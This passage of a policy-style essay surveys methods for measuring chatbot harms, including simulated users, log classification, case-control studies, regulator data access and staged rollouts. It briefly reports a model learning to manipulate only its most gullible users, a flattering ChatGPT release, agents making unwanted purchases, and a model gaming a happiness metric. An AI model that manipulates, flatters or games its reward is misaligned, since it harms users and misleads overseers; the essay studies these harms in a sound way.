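Researchers can also have an AI play the user in simulated conversations that span months. This method suits testing before release, including conversations that nobody should try on a vulnerable person. Using simulated users, Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to manipulate only its most gullible users. A company could use such tests to reject a version of its assistant, but simulated users are too limited to establish that a version is safe.

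### Companies' logs and incident counts

A company can have software classify millions of chats and show its researchers only the totals. Anthropic did this to find conversations in which users handed over their judgement to Claude. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* analysed more than 4 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Classifying chats with software shows how common a kind of conversation is, at a modest cost to a company that already holds the data.

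Software that analyses conversations is much less reliable as a guide to how people feel. Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask people directly whether they are lonely, but software can only infer this from what they typed, and people may feel despair without mentioning it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that unless researchers have properly checked such inferences, they are at best weak approximations that hold only in a particular context. To check them, a company could ask a random sample of users to fill in a standard questionnaire and compare their scores with the software's estimates.

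Companies can measure some things without learning any individual's answer. Suppose an app on each user's phone checks for signs of suicidal planning and reports the true result with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. No single report reveals much. If the true share is p, the share of phones reporting "yes" is

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p,

so the company can work backwards to p. The drawback is the added noise. With a million users, the margin of error on p would be about 0.17 percentage points, which is larger than OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. With 100 million users it would be 0.017 points. Only the largest companies could measure rare problems this way.

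Incident reports, error rates and random checks of finished tasks are useful for detecting specific failures, such as an agent making an unwanted purchase, but they won't reveal the gradual loss of a skill or friendship.

### Case-control studies and health registries

For rare harms, researchers can start with people who are already ill and compare their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who stayed well. Suppose 15% of patients with a first psychotic episode had regularly had long nightly conversations before their first symptoms, compared with 10% of the others. The ratio of the odds is

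(0.15 / 0.85) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 1.6.

About 680 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of that size, whereas a trial of a rare harm can need hundreds of thousands. Epidemiologists used this design in 1950 to link smoking to lung cancer.

The comparison can mislead if patients or their families, looking for an explanation, remember chatbot use that others forget. Dated chat histories would largely solve this. The design also can't rule out a shared cause, such as insomnia, that leads to both nightly chats and illness.

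Denmark and Sweden have national registers of hospital diagnoses, which let researchers follow people for decades without losing track of many of them. But the registers don't record who uses a chatbot, so users would have to let researchers link their chatbot histories to their medical records, which is a lot to ask. Several hospitals would also have to recruit patients together.

### Court documents and whistleblowers

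Internal messages and former employees can show what a company knew and why it made a decision. The best account of why OpenAI chose its flattering model in April 2025 came from current and former employees who spoke to The New York Times. Lawsuits can force companies to release test results that no voluntary programme would include.

Evidence from lawsuits and employees is patchy and slow to arrive. Lawyers choose the documents that help their side, employees see only part of a company, and judges often seal records. Courts would help most by releasing A/B test results along with correspondence, because outsiders could then judge a product's effects for themselves.

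### Which study for which worry?

| Worry | Most informative study | Result that would count against the worry |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | A year-long trial of an ordinary and a less flattering assistant | Users of both get on equally well with other people, according to those people too |
| Ads | A year-long holdout | No meaningful difference in regret, trust or the value of ChatGPT |
| Agents | Checks of randomly chosen tasks, with people doing the same errands for comparison | Agents make no more costly mistakes than people do, and outsiders complain no more often |
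| Relationships | A paid break of several months that also surveys friends and partners | Neither the users nor the people close to them notice an improvement |
| Severe harm | A case-control study with dated chat histories | Patients had used chatbots no more than similar people before they fell ill |
| Skills | A long trial that ends with a supervised test without AI | People who had the assistant do as well unaided as people who did not |
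| Shared knowledge | A comparison of communities or subjects with high and low AI use | Public contributions hold up equally well where use is high |

A null result counts against a worry only if the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter.

### Who can obtain the data?

The EU has the strongest general powers. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT came under the strictest tier of the EU's law on online platforms on 31 August 2026. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to minors and to users' mental well-being.

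*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request non-public data to study these risks and OpenAI's efforts to reduce them, while Article 39 requires a public archive of ads. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function, and has yet to settle how far the duties cover conversations that involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system". The study of relationships and severe harm depends almost entirely on what the Commission decides.

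Experience with other platforms suggests that access will be slow. The EU adopted the detailed procedure for non-public data in July 2025 and opened its request portal that October. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) reports that platforms have delayed or refused requests even for public data, and that researchers may not know enough about a company's records to specify the data they need. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), researchers have had requests rejected without explanation, and the data they receive differ from what ordinary users see. Article 40 covers only data a company already has, so a researcher can't use it to make OpenAI run a holdout.

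The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from engagement. The answers could reveal studies that nobody outside the companies knows about. But the commission must protect trade secrets, and it can take years to report. It published its findings on social media and video services in September 2024, almost four years after ordering the companies that run them to supply information.

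California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots signed in October 2025, requires companies to have suicide-prevention procedures, tell users that they are talking to an AI and regularly remind minors of it, according to the Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025). From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret by itself, because it could rise if more users are in distress, if the software detects distress better or if the product has more users. California could make it much more useful by also requiring companies to report how many users they have and how often their software fails to detect distress or flags it wrongly.

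The rest of the evidence depends on what companies choose to release. OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in crisis and Anthropic's account of its agents' unintended actions were valuable, and no law seems to have required them. But a company can choose which questions to study and can stop publishing when the numbers get worse.

Companies have good reasons to limit access to their data. Chats contain some of the most private things people write and can identify someone even without names. Details of training and security can help competitors or attackers. Neither reason justifies withholding aggregate figures, such as the share of agent tasks that ended in a refund. Researchers who need the chats themselves could analyse them on a secure computer that releases only aggregate figures, with users' consent wherever possible.

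Making researchers independent is harder. Someone who needs OpenAI's permission for the next study has a reason to soften any criticism in this one, and the company can decline a proposal that looks likely to embarrass it. Meta's agreement not to block publication of the Facebook and Instagram study solved only part of this problem. A public body could choose the questions and the researchers, with companies paying into a common fund.

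### How should researchers measure well-being?

Several of these studies need a measure of whether people are better off. Ruan and colleagues propose "Flourishing Metrics", which would measure different parts of life separately, using both questionnaires and records of behaviour. They also propose a "Return on Flourishing", which would weigh how much an AI system improves people's lives, relative to what would have happened without it, against the resources, risks and missed opportunities involved.

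Ruan and colleagues ask the right question, but estimating what would have happened without the system requires a trial, a holdout group or a good natural experiment. They acknowledge that they have not tested their framework in a field trial and that it is not ready for use as a reward signal. For now, a few established questionnaires on loneliness, life satisfaction and relationships would be more useful than a new overall score, if every company used them in the same form.

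Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build long-term measures of this kind into training. This could reduce the short-term bias of thumbs-up ratings, but it would also turn well-being into a proxy metric. A model rewarded when users say they are happy could learn to get them to say so without making them happier. Companies that train on one measure should therefore evaluate the model with others, preferably collected outside the app.

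### The evidence dilemma

The best of these studies would take years, while companies are releasing new products every few months. The International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this problem the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Rules based on early evidence may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected until the damage is hard to undo.

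The four-week ChatGPT trial shows the danger of acting too early. A regulator who had encouraged voice assistants because of its first report would have relied on a result that disappeared in the updated analysis. Early rules can also take away benefits, such as a chatbot that helps someone with no access to a therapist. Large companies can also handle the resulting paperwork more easily than smaller competitors.

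Social media shows the risk of waiting to study a new technology. The largest experiment on quitting Facebook reported its results on users' emotional state 21 years after the site opened, when a generation had already grown up with it. Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty about slow harms is a reason to study them better, not simply to give them lower priority. They want safeguards that target mechanisms supported by evidence while preserving useful help and users' choice. By that standard, there is already a strong case for testing models for flattery before release, but only a weak one for a general limit on hours of use.

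A middle course is to release new features in stages and measure their effects at each stage. OpenAI already releases features in stages; for example, it offered dots to Pro subscribers before Plus subscribers. But people who pay $100 a month differ from people who pay less, so comparing them reveals little about the effects of dots. If OpenAI had instead given dots to a random half of Plus subscribers in December and to the rest in March, it could have compared two similar groups for three months, probably with enough people to detect a doubling of a harm that affects one in 10,000. A regulator could require this for features that spend money or act as companions, and agree beforehand which results would pause the rollout.

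Three months would still be too short to detect a loss of skill or a change in friendships, so the company should keep a small holdout group without dots for several years. Its members would lose out if dots turn out to save people money, so they should be paid volunteers who are free to leave.
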